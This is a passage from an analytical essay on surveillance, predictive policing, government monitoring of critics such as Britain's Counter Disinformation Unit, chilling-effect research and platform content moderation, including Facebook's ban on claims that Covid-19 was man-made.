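The share of arrests from each ethnic group was about the same on days when the algorithm chose the boxes as on days when analysts did. Police made roughly twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes, but those boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about equal in two divisions and lower in the algorithm's boxes in the third. This is evidence against the fear that the software itself would make arrests more biased. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether the arrests were fair to begin with, because an analyst and an algorithm may share the same bias. They also had no data on people whom officers stopped or searched but didn't arrest.

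The results from Oakland and Los Angeles are compatible. The Los Angeles trials covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report themselves, so the record depends less on patrols. Drug offences have no victim to report them, and officers find most of them by looking. Brantingham and colleagues expect their result to hold elsewhere for the same crimes and methods, but think pessimism may be justified if the software learns from arrests or from crimes that police have discretion over.

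When a predicted crime doesn't happen, researchers usually can't tell whether the forecast was wrong or the patrol it prompted deterred the crime. Deterrence wasn't an issue in Plainfield, New Jersey, because the city had bought PredPol's software (the company later renamed itself Geolitica) but hardly used it. For *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), The Markup compared 23,631 predictions from 2018 with the city's crime reports. Fewer than half a per cent matched a reported crime in type, place and shift. The rate was 0.6 per cent for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1 per cent for burglary.

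These percentages make the software look worse than it was. It issued 80 predictions a day in a city that recorded about one relevant crime a day. Even if it had anticipated every crime, with one prediction matching each, only 1.4 per cent of its predictions would have been right. The fairer measure is the share of crimes it anticipated, which was 10 per cent (34 of 336). The Markup judged this slightly better than throwing darts at a map. The check counted only reported crimes, so it may have missed some correct predictions.

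The Plainfield police eventually dropped the software, but they hadn't measured its accuracy. Captain David Guarino told the reporters, "I don’t believe we really used it that often, if at all." Geolitica's website quoted a retired Plainfield sergeant praising a prediction that had been ten feet from a robbery. A hit like that is easy to remember, but people don't notice the thousands of misses until someone counts them. The reporters could count them because Geolitica's forecasts for dozens of cities had been on an unprotected server and Plainfield answered a public records request.

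### Programmes since then

Geolitica closed at the end of 2023 without announcing any improvement in its forecasts. SoundThinking, a larger police-technology company, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to a SoundThinking patrol-management product, but didn't buy the crime-prediction code. American police forces that had used the forecasts could therefore change systems without first deciding whether the old one had worked.

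Britain is expanding its use of AI in policing. Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police, announced plans to invest £115 million in PoliceAI, a programme covering all 43 forces in England and Wales. The tools range from administrative software to facial recognition, crime prediction and risk scores for individuals. In 2025 the group objected to a government attempt to use personal data on hundreds of thousands of people to predict who was most likely to kill. Open Rights Group campaigns against such systems. The spending plan is not evidence of how well they work. The European Union has banned some predictions of individual criminality.

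The British government could avoid some of Chicago's difficulties by assigning new tools to areas at random, recording what officers did with each alert, and testing every new version before replacing it. Police in Los Angeles ran such a trial without stopping their normal work. In Bryan's report, Andrew Papachristos, the sociologist whose research inspired the Chicago list, argued that nobody would know what worked until the police published how people got onto the list and what happened to them afterwards.

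A forecast can also lead officials to ask why crime happens in a particular place. In Newark, New Jersey, a method that combines crime data with land-use information showed that many serious assaults took place in vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces. This is closer to what Argyris called double-loop learning, because Newark questioned how the city used its land, not only where to send patrols.

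### From crime to dissent

All the measurements from Chicago, Los Angeles and Plainfield concern crime, but Isaac cites a 2018 report that Palantir, an American data-analysis company, sold predictive-policing technology to Israel for targeting Palestinian dissidents. A sale doesn't show how the technology performed, so the claims about dissent that follow are inferences.

The feedback loop would probably be stronger in a system that looks for dissent. Burglary victims call the police, so burglaries can enter the record even where police don't patrol. Some people inform on their neighbours' opinions, but officials learn of most critical remarks only if somebody is already watching the place where people make them. Suppose two towns are equally unhappy with a policy, and analysts have flagged 11 posts in one and 10 in the other. If the analysts then read the first town's forums more closely,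 they will find more criticism there and may conclude that the town has a special problem with agitators. Officials could spend years managing that town without noticing that people everywhere dislike the policy.

The mistake would also be harder to discover. Reporters could check Plainfield's forecasts against crime reports, which recorded where robberies happened, but no independent record exists of people who were about to organise a protest.

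Some evidence from ordinary policing suggests that people might become less willing to speak to officials. Isaac cites an estimate that residents of minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. The Markup mentions a study of New York in which neighbourhoods where police used more force made fewer calls to 311, the city's line for matters such as potholes and tax bills. So a city where people fear the police may lose information that has nothing to do with crime. However, both studies measured reactions to violence. Being on a list or in a target box may have a much smaller effect, especially if people don't know about it.

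Researchers, reporters, civil liberties lawyers and an inspector general exposed the faults in Chicago's list, which was not designed to find any of them. A system that looks for critics of the government could well flag the reporters and lawyers trying to examine it, so this kind of scrutiny would also be less dependable.

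## Government monitoring of critics in democracies

Democratic governments also use software to monitor what people say about their policies. Britain did so during the Covid-19 pandemic, and both sides of the dispute over this monitoring later gave detailed evidence to the public inquiry. Storey (2025), the senior official responsible for the government's Counter Disinformation Unit (CDU), explained the unit's purpose and what its staff could do. Carlo (2026), the director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, described whose speech was recorded in the files. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the most specific safeguards Storey describes concern the posts that staff could refer to social media companies, while most of Carlo's examples concern what staff recorded.

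The unit began in 2019 as a temporary group of officials from several departments, set up mainly because of Russian disinformation and fears about elections. The government reactivated it on 5 March 2020 and later made it permanent. Ministers told it to look for false claims that could harm public health, public safety or national security. Staff covered both disinformation, which people spread to deceive, and misinformation, which they spread by mistake, because they could rarely tell what a writer intended. They searched public posts for keywords and sent reports to other departments. If a post seemed to break a platform's rules, they could ask the company to review it.

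From January 2021 to August 2023, an AI company called Logically did much of the searching under contracts worth about £1.9 million in total. Storey says that the contracts prevented Logically from monitoring individuals, and that the unit did not focus on criticism of government policy. Staff could not refer posts by journalists or elected politicians to the platforms, and a more experienced colleague checked every referral. The unit did not finish combining its rules into a single policy until March 2023, though Storey says the practices were older.

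Two other bodies did similar work. The Rapid Response Unit, in the Cabinet Office, tracked news and social media for the whole government. The 77th Brigade, an army unit that specialises in information operations, supported the Rapid Response Unit. Journalists often attribute the work of both to the CDU.

### Whose criticism the British units recorded

Most of the evidence comes from people who used their legal right to ask what data the government or its contractors held on them.

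| Critic | Recorded criticism | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| David Davis, Conservative MP | Posts "highly critical of the government", probably about the modelling behind the first lockdown | CDU |
| Molly Kingsley, schools campaigner | School closures were "unforgivable" | CDU |
| Silkie Carlo | Vaccine passports resembled compulsory vaccination | Logically, for the CDU |
| Caroline Lucas, Green MP | The government had prepared badly for the pandemic | 77th Brigade, for the Rapid Response Unit |
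| Jennifer Rankin, journalist | Britain had stayed out of a European purchasing scheme | 77th Brigade |

Logically, a government contractor, reported that Carlo's post might break Twitter's rules because it "speculates" and "distorts facts". Its reports on misinformation also included a post by one of her colleagues that linked to a petition against vaccine passports on Parliament's website. The petition had more than 275,000 signatures. At the time, a different part of the government from the one that had hired Logically was holding a public consultation on vaccine passports.

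The rule about journalists and politicians didn't prevent any of this, because it applied only to referrals. It also didn't cover campaigners, academics or anyone else. Carlo found that the Rapid Response Unit's reports included members of the public with small followings. An MP can raise a complaint in Parliament whatever a contractor writes about it, but the first nurse or parent to notice a problem may be able to raise it only on social media.

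Government monitors have mislabelled some critics. In 2021 the broadcaster Julia Hartley-Brewer responded "No. No. No." to a news story about ministers urging parents to vaccinate their children. The British government's Rapid Response Unit called her a "known vaccine sceptic" in a report that went to 64 British officials and to counter-terrorism officials in the United States. Hartley-Brewer was vaccinated and regularly discussed the benefits of vaccines on air. She found out about the report only because she asked for the data held on her. The government later apologised and accepted that the description was inaccurate and not impartial.

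A former member of the 77th Brigade told Carlo that he had expected to look for foreign propaganda, but his team instead collected posts by people who appeared to be British and were unhappy with the government, including Labour activists worried about a shortage of ventilators. He said the Cabinet Office's reactions to one day's posts determined what the team searched for the next day. This resembles the feedback loop in predictive policing, except that officials' interests steered the search. The source is anonymous and spoke to a group campaigning against the units, but documents support part of his account. According to Carlo, a presentation the brigade prepared on 27 March 2020 recorded almost entirely British speech, and its summary mentioned narratives that "question government decision making".

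### Whether the recorded critics were right

Rankin correctly reported that Britain had decided not to join the European Union's scheme for buying medical equipment, and the government confirmed this within days. The soldiers had labelled her report "malinformation", which they defined as potentially true information intended to cause harm, so verifying its accuracy would not have removed her from the file.

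According to Starkey (2026), in *Covid Inquiry 'endorsed state-backed surveillance of lockdown critics'*, government units logged articles in which Carl Heneghan, an Oxford epidemiologist, questioned the data used to justify the second lockdown. Critics of the modelling were partly right. In November 2020 the UK Statistics Authority, an official watchdog, also criticised the government for using data without publishing enough information to support it. That supports the demand for openness but doesn't show that the second lockdown was a mistake. The Rapid Response Unit flagged a Daily Mail article on the same modelling because it could "affect compliance" with the restrictions. Carlo points out that the officials' emails identified no error in the article. The health department posted publicly that the article was misleading, but deleted the post before the newspaper published its response.

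In August 2021 the CDU also examined who was sharing a newspaper story about compulsory booster vaccinations for care-home staff and travellers, and noted their apparent attitudes to vaccines. The Independent's *Covid-19 inquiry latest* (2026) reports that the inquiry has since concluded that compulsory vaccination of care workers was a "political" decision, not led by clinical advice. People who doubted the policy's medical basis therefore had a point, whatever else they believed about vaccines.

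Other criticism can't be marked right or wrong in this way. School closures set many pupils back, as Kingsley had warned, but "unforgivable" is a moral judgement that also depends on how many infections the closures prevented. Whether a vaccine passport amounts to compulsion depends on how much of ordinary life a person can lead without one.

Nobody has shown that the monitoring delayed the correction of any of these policies. The best-known critics kept writing and broadcasting, and in December 2021 Conservative MPs rebelled in large numbers against compulsory Covid passes. But the reports may have made useful criticism look like a threat. Alexandre de Figueiredo, a statistician who studied public confidence in vaccines, had published research on how vaccine passports might reduce that confidence. Officials who wanted more people vaccinated had good reason to read his research, but Logically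 recorded some of his posts in a report on possible breaches of platform rules, where officials would be unlikely to look for advice.

### The inquiry and the unit's successors

The government maintains that the CDU helped to identify false information that endangered public health, and that the platforms alone decided what to do about it. Hallett (2026), the inquiry's chair, covered the unit in her investigation of vaccines, *Module 4 Report*. Starkey quotes her as finding "in principle, nothing unlawful or inappropriate" about monitoring vaccine-related material online, and reports that she judged the unit's work "lawful, necessary and proportionate". The unit's own policy required staff to meet a standard with the same three words, so she may have been describing the rule more than judging each file. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, found no evidence that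 the unit had misused data.

Big Brother Watch complains in *Covid Inquiry buried evidence of state surveillance* (2026) that the inquiry's report left out Carlo's evidence. The inquiry did acknowledge that some vaccine-injured people and bereaved families felt stigmatised and ignored when their posts were labelled misinformation. The same report found compensation for vaccine injuries inadequate, according to *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 4 report* (2026) by Garden Court North, the chambers whose barristers represented the injured and bereaved. These people had first-hand knowledge of a rare harm, and some posted about it where false stories about vaccines were also common.

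It is hard to know how often the CDU was wrong, because the government won't publish the posts the unit referred to platforms. Ministers said platforms had found that more than 90 per cent of its referrals during the pandemic broke their rules. X, formerly Twitter, told Big Brother Watch that 58 per cent of the posts the unit flagged to it between November 2020 and February 2023 broke no rule. If both figures are correct and cover the same period, X received at most about 17 per cent of the referrals, even assuming the other platforms found that every post referred to them broke their rules.

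Outside scrutiny was weaker than in Chicago, where an inspector general could see internal data. The department fully refused 19 of Big Brother Watch's 20 or more information requests about the CDU. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee complained that the government would not let it oversee the unit, according to Big Brother Watch's *Inside Whitehall's Ministry of Truth* (2023). Storey also told the inquiry that contacting platforms was not part of the Rapid Response Unit's job, but emails Carlo obtained show that it flagged posts to social networks in April 2020, including a courier's description of his route delivering Covid tests.

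In November 2023 the UK government renamed its Counter Disinformation Unit the National Security Online Information Team. Big Brother Watch claims that "censorship" by the unit has fallen by 95 per cent since the group began its campaign. The figure is the group's own, and fewer referrals don't necessarily mean less monitoring. Big Brother Watch's *Ministry of Truth* lists an August 2025 Telegraph report that the team was monitoring complaints of "two-tier policing", the accusation that police treat some groups more harshly than others. Such complaints may accompany false rumours during a riot, but they are also ordinary criticism of the police.

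The team's future is uncertain. Andy Burnham abolished its department soon after becoming prime minister, and RUSI's *Burnham’s Opportunity to Rethink Information Resilience* welcomed the decision to give the culture department the lead. In September 2026 Burnham announced a National Centre for Information Defence to "detect, attribute and disrupt" disinformation by hostile states. The centre may take over work from several departments, but Martin (2026), in *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation*, found few details of how it would operate. The earlier units came to monitor domestic critics, and Hurfurt (2026), in *Burnham’s disinformation unit could repeat Covid-era censorship*, fears, based on their record, that the new centre will too.

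### Police monitoring of opponents of AI data centres

In the United States, police have treated opposition to a new industry as a possible sign of terrorism. In December 2025 the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, an office inside the Philadelphia Police Department that shares intelligence with other agencies, circulated a confidential bulletin about AI data centres. The Intercept published the bulletin on 1 June 2026 in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026), and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) confirmed the document.

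The analysts wrote that "domestic violent extremists" were probably interested in attacking data centres, physically or through computer networks. As evidence of a safety risk, they cited unidentified people, apparently from the Philadelphia area, who had written about sabotaging data centres or burning them down. Police should look into threats of arson, even if most are never carried out. But the analysts acknowledged having no specific information about plans to attack data centres in the area. Their other examples included a Facebook meme and references to the anti-robot movement in the science fiction novel *Dune*.

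They also expected opposition to take the form of vandalism, protests or "more disruptive First Amendment activity", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The First Amendment to the US constitution protects speech and peaceful assembly. Sledge and Biddle found that the bulletin listed such disruptive activity as an indicator of risk from violent extremists and named three planned facilities that could attract protests.

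Even if every saboteur in a region had first attended a protest, attendance would be a poor way to identify them. Suppose 10,000 people oppose a data centre, two of them plan to sabotage it, and 3,000 attend protests, including those two. The chance of being a saboteur is 1 in 5,000 for a random opponent and 1 in 1,500 for a random protester. Knowing that someone attended a protest more than triples the probability, but 2,998 of the 3,000 protesters are still harmless. Looking instead for posts that name a building and a date would narrow the search much more and leave nearly all the protesters alone.

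Analysts collected the posts and sent the bulletin through a national network of local, state and federal agencies. This documented use does not show whether any officer then questioned an opponent or watched a meeting more closely.

Labels of this sort have caused harm elsewhere. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2023) wrote to the Department of Homeland Security about protests against a police training centre in Atlanta. Between December 2022 and May 2023, Georgia authorities obtained at least 17 arrest warrants using sworn statements that wrongly claimed the department had classified a protest group as domestic violent extremists. The people named in the warrants included a legal observer and three people who ran a bail fund. In 2010, Pennsylvania's governor apologised after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of fracking.

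Other agencies shared the Philadelphia analysts' concern. Gizmodo mentions that WIRED had obtained a collection of reports on "anti-tech extremists" by the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and other intelligence centres. A collection of this size can make a threat look well established even if the agencies are mostly citing one another. It also gives local officials an excuse to treat residents' complaints as a security matter. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, called the concerns about data centres "legitimate, popular political concerns".

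### Protest surveillance in France and the United States

France has used stronger tools against much larger protests. In the autumn of 2026, students protested against teacher shortages, decaying school buildings and Parcoursup, the algorithmic system that allocates university places. The yellow vest movement joined them, and the interior ministry counted 550,000 people at 110 marches on 17 October. Mushro (2026) writes in *France’s Protests Reveal Europe’s Expanding Surveillance of Dissent* that the government put spyware on organisers' phones, had apps taken down, and used cameras with software that scans crowds for potentially violent events. France originally authorised algorithmic cameras as an experiment for the 2024 Olympics, under a law that excluded facial recognition.

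The cameras and the spyware raise different problems. Camera software that detects a surge in a crowd could help police prevent people from being crushed, and it doesn't need anyone's name or opinions. Spyware on an organiser's phone can detect dissent early by revealing who else is involved and what they plan before they announce anything. Mushro's article, an opinion piece written during the protests, doesn't establish how well either tool worked.

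She compares France with Catalonia, where the evidence has had longer to accumulate. Researchers at Citizen Lab identified at least 65 people connected with the independence movement who had been targeted with spyware. Spanish police asked the software site GitHub to block an app belonging to the protest group Tsunami Democràtic, which they called a criminal organisation that promoted terrorist attacks. The group had committed itself to nonviolence, but it had also shut down Barcelona's airport and blocked a motorway for 30 hours, so police had a real public order problem. The terrorism investigation lasted nearly five years and ended in 2024 on a procedural ruling, without a conviction.

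In the United States, cameras made by Flock Safety record passing licence plates, and police forces can search one another's records. Bondank (2026), in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance*, warns that the system can track dissenters. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, analysed more than 12 million searches and found that over 50 agencies had run hundreds of them in connection with protests. Some officers were probably investigating a crime at a protest, which is ordinary police work, but when an officer gives only "protest" as the reason for a search, there is no way to tell. Those searches are a tiny share of the total, so there is firm evidence that officers sometimes search for protesters, but not that they routinely follow everyone who attends a march.

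The American government has gone further with foreigners. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for terrorist groups. Since June 2025 the government has told applicants for student visas to make their accounts public so that officials can look for hostility to the United States. In a trial that summer, an official testified that analysts had reviewed a list of more than 5,000 people, most of them from a website that names critics of Israel. A federal judge ruled in September that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreign students and academics for their pro-Palestinian views. The documents in that case show officials acting on opinions, with deportation as the possible penalty, rather than mostly recording them as in the British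 files.

Surveillance can also affect people long after a protest has ended. Privacy International's *Protest surveillance into court* describes how prosecutors in Europe, Asia, Africa and the Americas have used material gathered at protests in criminal cases. Defendants often couldn't find out how police had collected it, or whether police had deleted footage that would have helped them.

### When monitoring protects people

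In early 2020, false stories linking Covid-19 to 5G spread widely online in Britain, and people damaged mobile phone masts, which could have left others nearby unable to call an ambulance. Storey explains that her officials worked with Twitter so that users who searched for the two subjects together saw a link to accurate information. Health officials also learned from monitoring which rumours to answer, such as the claim that doctors would use a particular ethnic group as "guinea pigs" for the vaccine. This kind of monitoring resembles error correction because it helps a government learn what people fear.

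Democracies also face real foreign interference. Storey mentions a network of 65 Facebook and 243 Instagram accounts that originated in Russia and tried to discredit two Western vaccines. In March 2022 the Russian embassy in London claimed on Twitter that injured pregnant women at a bombed hospital in Mariupol were actors. The UK's Counter Disinformation Unit (CDU) reported the post, and Twitter removed it. Jankowicz (2026), in *The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation*, quotes Burnham describing an "industrial-scale assault" on the information that Britons receive. Carlo accepts that governments have a legitimate role in countering hostile states.

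Officials could deal with the masts, the Russian accounts and the embassy's post without recording what David Davis thought about lockdown modelling, because each case involved a factual claim they could check, a hidden foreign operator or damage to property. The former soldier thought that watching domestic critics could even have distracted his unit and made it miss foreign propaganda. He suspected a Chinese campaign in favour of lockdowns but couldn't show that the unit had missed one.

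Police may also need information to protect protesters. Before the far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in August 2017, police had gathered useful intelligence about the likely violence. An independent review led by the lawyer Timothy Heaphy found that the police planned badly, failed to keep the opposing groups apart and stood back from fights. A man who had attended the rally then drove his car into a crowd of counter-protesters and killed Heather Heyer. The case is a good argument for watching for threats against a march, though the lack of a workable plan was a bigger problem in Charlottesville than a lack of information.

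### Whether monitoring makes people speak less

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech or action because they fear being watched or punished. People can react to monitoring only if they know or suspect it exists. Hardly anyone knew what the British units were recording during the pandemic, so the files can't have silenced many critics at the time. The revelations in 2023 may have silenced many, but exposing the units was the only way to hold them to account.

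The best-known studies use a similar revelation. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed how much internet traffic the agency could collect. Jon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on subjects that the Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. He counted monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014 and fitted a model of this form:

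*views = a + bt + cA + dm + error*

Here *t* is the month, *A* is 0 before the disclosures and 1 afterwards, and *m* is the number of months since them. *b* is the existing trend, *c* is any sudden change, and *d* is the change in the trend. Penney found that monthly views fell suddenly and that the trend turned from rising to falling. Views had climbed from a low of about 2.2 million to 3.0 million just before June 2013. They fell to 2.2 million within two months, a drop of 27 per cent, and stayed below that level until the data ended.

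The study's comparison articles didn't show the same pattern, so a general decline in Wikipedia's traffic is an unlikely explanation. The Boston Marathon bombing is harder to rule out. It probably sent many people to articles about terrorism in April 2013, and some of the fall from the peak may have been this interest wearing off. Traffic also ended up only a little below its earlier low. The study is good evidence that something changed in the middle of 2013, but the 27 per cent figure probably exaggerates how much of the change was due to fear.

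In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied 282 search terms in 11 countries. They asked people to rate how likely each term was to get them into trouble with the American government or to embarrass them. They then compared searches before and after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures using Google Trends, which gives each term's popularity on a scale of 0 to 100. If risky terms fell from 50 to 48 while harmless ones rose from 50 to 51, the estimated effect would be minus 3, because the harmless terms show how searches for the risky ones would probably have changed without the disclosures.

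In an early version of the paper, searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government fell by a little over 2 points. In the United States these were the main terms affected, while in other countries people also searched less for personally sensitive subjects. The effect is much smaller than the one Penney found, but the comparison with harmless terms makes it more convincing. Neither study could follow individuals, so it's unclear whether a few people stopped completely or many became slightly more careful. They also measured reading and searching, which come before dissent, rather than dissent itself.

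Elizabeth Stoycheff's experiment, published in 2016 as *Under Surveillance*, measured something closer to speech. She showed 255 people an invented Facebook post about American air strikes against Islamic State and asked whether they would comment on it, share it or like it. A randomly chosen group had first read a reminder that the government might monitor what they did online. The people it made less willing to speak were mainly those who believed surveillance was justified and thought most Americans disagreed with them. Supporting surveillance therefore didn't protect people from its effects. But the participants reported only what they would do, on one subject, minutes after the reminder.

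In 2013, the writers' organisation PEN America surveyed 528 American writers, and 16 per cent said they had avoided writing or speaking about a particular topic because of surveillance. This figure may be unreliable, because writers who were worried about surveillance may have been more likely to answer, and people can't always tell why they dropped a subject.

Several studies found little or no effect. In *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, Sören Preibusch (2015) used search and browsing records to see whether people took more care of their privacy after the disclosures. Interest in the subject rose briefly, then faded, with no lasting change in habits. This is compatible with Marthews and Tucker's findings, because avoiding a search takes no effort, while learning to use encryption does. Preibusch's findings suggest that much of the public soon stopped thinking about surveillance.

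Open punishment may backfire. *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel, 2020) analysed more than 300 million tweets from Saudi Arabia, where the government had imprisoned well-known critics. After their release, these critics criticised the government less, but their followers criticised it more, and other prominent critics carried on. Their arrests attracted attention because they were famous, so the result may not apply to somebody whom officials visit quietly before anyone has heard of them.

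Newer research focuses more on how surveillance changes relationships. In his 2025 book, also called *Chilling Effects*, Penney argues that people who feel watched fall silent and also conform to what they think others expect. For *"I started seeing shadows everywhere"* (2023), Amy Stevens and colleagues interviewed people in Zimbabwe who described distrusting colleagues and withdrawing from political groups. Interviews can't show how common this is, and Zimbabwe's security forces are much more violent than Britain's. Still, people who no longer trust their colleagues will find it harder to learn that others have noticed the same fault.

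How much a small average effect matters could depend on how many people notice a fault and which of them keep quiet. If each person who notices has a 5 per cent chance of keeping quiet because of surveillance, and three people notice independently, all three will keep quiet about once in 8,000 cases. If only one person notices, society loses the objection once in 20. Stoycheff's result also suggests that surveillance mostly silences people who already think they are outnumbered. If half of those people keep quiet, and all three who notice the fault belong to that group, the chance of losing all three objections rises to one in eight, even if everybody else speaks as freely as before.

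## Content moderation: removing disputed claims or adding notes to them

The British units could ask a social media company to review a post, but the company decided whether to remove it. Companies also write their own rules about what users may claim and use software to find posts that break them. Unlike Chinese censors, who answer to the state, companies can drop a rule they think was a mistake. Facebook did this in 2021 with a rule about where Covid-19 came from.

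### Facebook's ban on calling Covid-19 man-made

On 8 February 2021, Facebook announced that it would remove claims that the Covid-19 virus was man-made or manufactured. It added them to its list of banned false claims about Covid-19 and vaccines in a running notice, *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020). According to FOX 7 Austin's *Facebook ends ban on posts claiming COVID-19 is man-made*, Facebook's reason was that leading health organisations, including the World Health Organization (WHO), had "debunked" the claim.

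The WHO was still investigating the origin of the virus, and one of its teams was in Wuhan that week working with Chinese scientists. The day after Facebook's announcement, the team's leader called a laboratory accident extremely unlikely. Later the same week, the WHO's director-general said all hypotheses remained open.

The wording of the ban also blurred the difference between the claim that somebody engineered the virus and the claim that a natural virus escaped from a laboratory studying it. Only the first would make the virus man-made. But an Associated Press report in Firstpost (2021) described the banned claim as the virus having been "created in a Chinese lab", and a user who suspected an accident couldn't be sure that Facebook's moderators would see the difference.

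Nobody discovered the origin over the next three months, but more people with authority said publicly that they didn't know it. In mid-May, 18 scientists wrote in the journal *Science* that a natural origin and a laboratory accident both remained viable. On 23 May, the Wall Street Journal reported American intelligence that three researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had fallen ill in November 2019. On 26 May, President Biden ordered his intelligence agencies to investigate the origin (The Express Tribune, *Facebook no longer banning posts calling coronavirus 'man-made'*, 2021). Facebook lifted its 107-day-old ban that afternoon, citing "ongoing investigations" and advice from public health experts.

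The origin of COVID-19 is still unsettled. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group concluded that most of the available evidence pointed to a jump from animals to people, but it couldn't rule out a laboratory leak because China hadn't provided information the group had asked for. Many of the earliest known patients lived near a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals, and researchers found genetic material from the virus and from susceptible animals at the same stalls. The CIA, however, judged in January 2025 that a research-related origin was more likely, though with low confidence. The FBI also favours a laboratory origin, while several other American agencies have leaned towards a natural one. Nearly all of them think that nobody genetically engineered the virus, so the claim Facebook named has less support than the claim of a laboratory accident.

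Facebook's February 2021 ban on claims that COVID-19 was man-made was a mistake even if someone eventually proves that the virus came from the Wuhan market, because Facebook couldn't have known this at the time and removing posts did nothing to help find out. The same update banned claims that vaccines were toxic or didn't work, which researchers had tested in large trials. Moderators had no way to tell which entries on the list were based on trials and which on an unfinished investigation.

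The ban probably did little to delay the investigation, because the scientists, reporters and politicians who reopened the question had other ways to reach the public. It would have been a bigger obstacle for a hospital worker or laboratory technician who knew something relevant but had only a Facebook account.

### Whether the government was responsible

In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users, three of them doctors, argued that US federal officials had pushed platforms into suppressing their posts during the pandemic. The Supreme Court ruled against them in June 2024, by six votes to three, because they lacked standing to ask for an injunction. They hadn't shown that officials, rather than the platforms' own judgement, had caused the restrictions, or that officials were likely to cause more. The platforms had started removing such posts before many of their conversations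 with officials.

The court therefore didn't decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. The three dissenting judges thought that one of the users, the activist Jill Hines, had traced her restrictions to the White House well enough to sue, and that its pressure on Facebook was probably unconstitutional. Four weeks earlier, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association, the court had held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing views the government dislikes. Such coercion is illegal, but a user who sues has to connect a particular removal to a particular official. Usually only the company and the official know what they said to each other.

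### How often moderators make mistakes

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats an estimate that the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, first published that January. In December 2024 Meta was removing millions of posts and other items every day, and it thought one or two in every ten of these actions may have been mistakes. The estimate excludes action against large-scale spam. Meta published it while announcing that it would enforce its rules less strictly, so it had some reason to make the old system look bad, but companies seldom exaggerate their own errors.

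Meta uses "mistake" to mean that the item may not have broken its rules. A moderator who removed a post about a laboratory origin in March 2021 made no mistake in this sense. A company could reduce its measured error to zero and still enforce a wrong rule, just as Argyris's thermostat can hold a room at the wrong temperature.

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge a platform's decision to remove or hide their posts or suspend their accounts. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (February 2026) reported that users had appealed against 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and that the platforms had reversed almost 50 million of them (30 per cent). In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99 per cent of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms rather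 than national or EU law.

It would be wrong to conclude that platforms get 30 per cent of their decisions wrong, because the people who appeal aren't a random sample. Let *e* be the share of all decisions that are wrong, *w* the share of wrongly moderated users who appeal, and *c* the share of correctly moderated users who appeal. If the reviewers always reach the right answer, then

*share of appeals that succeed = ew / (ew + (1 − e)c)*

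Very different error rates can produce the same result:

| Decisions that are wrong (*e*) | Wrongly moderated users who appeal (*w*) | Correctly moderated users who appeal (*c*) | Appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 42% | 2% | 30% |
| 10% | 27% | 7% | 30% |
| 50% | 3% | 7% | 30% |

The middle row is perhaps the most natural guess, since people who did nothing wrong have more reason to complain, but the last row could also be right. Somebody who sells fake watches may routinely appeal every removal, while a nurse whose post about her hospital is removed may not appeal because she doesn't want to draw more attention to herself. If the users with the most to fear are the least likely to appeal, estimates based on appeals will be too low for mistakes about dissent in particular. Reviewers also make errors.

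Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. The Commission reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the cases they closed. The 52 per cent figure comes from an even more select group, at most a few thousand people who knew the bodies existed and thought the effort worthwhile. One of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, also hears complaints about posts that platforms have left up, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), so a platform can lose a case by removing too little.

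### Who speaks when nobody moderates

Platforms that remove nothing can also lose dissenters, because harassment by other users can have a chilling effect without any government involvement. In a 2017 survey by the Pew Research Center, 27 per cent of American adults said they had decided not to post something after seeing other people harassed online.

In an experiment published in 2019, Nathan Matias tested whether moderation can increase participation. Software pinned the rules, including one against abuse, to the top of randomly chosen discussions in a Reddit science forum run by volunteer moderators. The forum had about 13 million subscribers, and the experiment covered 2,190 discussions. Where the rules were pinned, newcomers were more than 8 percentage points more likely to follow them, and on average 70 per cent more newcomers took part. However, the forum was unusually strict about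 staying on the subject, and the experiment tested the effect of announcing rules, not of removing particular comments.

Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied what happened after Reddit closed two forums because of harassment in 2015. One forum targeted fat people and the other targeted Black people. Many of their members left the site. Those who stayed used at least 80 per cent less hate speech than before, although some who left may have carried on elsewhere.

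A company can enforce rules about how users treat one another without deciding which theory of a pandemic's origin is true. Enforcing them still takes judgement, and Mill's doubt about rules of tone applies, since the target of forceful criticism may well report it as abuse. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which has criticised over-zealous removal for years, argues that reforms can both reduce mistakes and protect marginalised users. It objected when Meta relaxed its rules in a way that allowed more hostility towards LGBTQ people.

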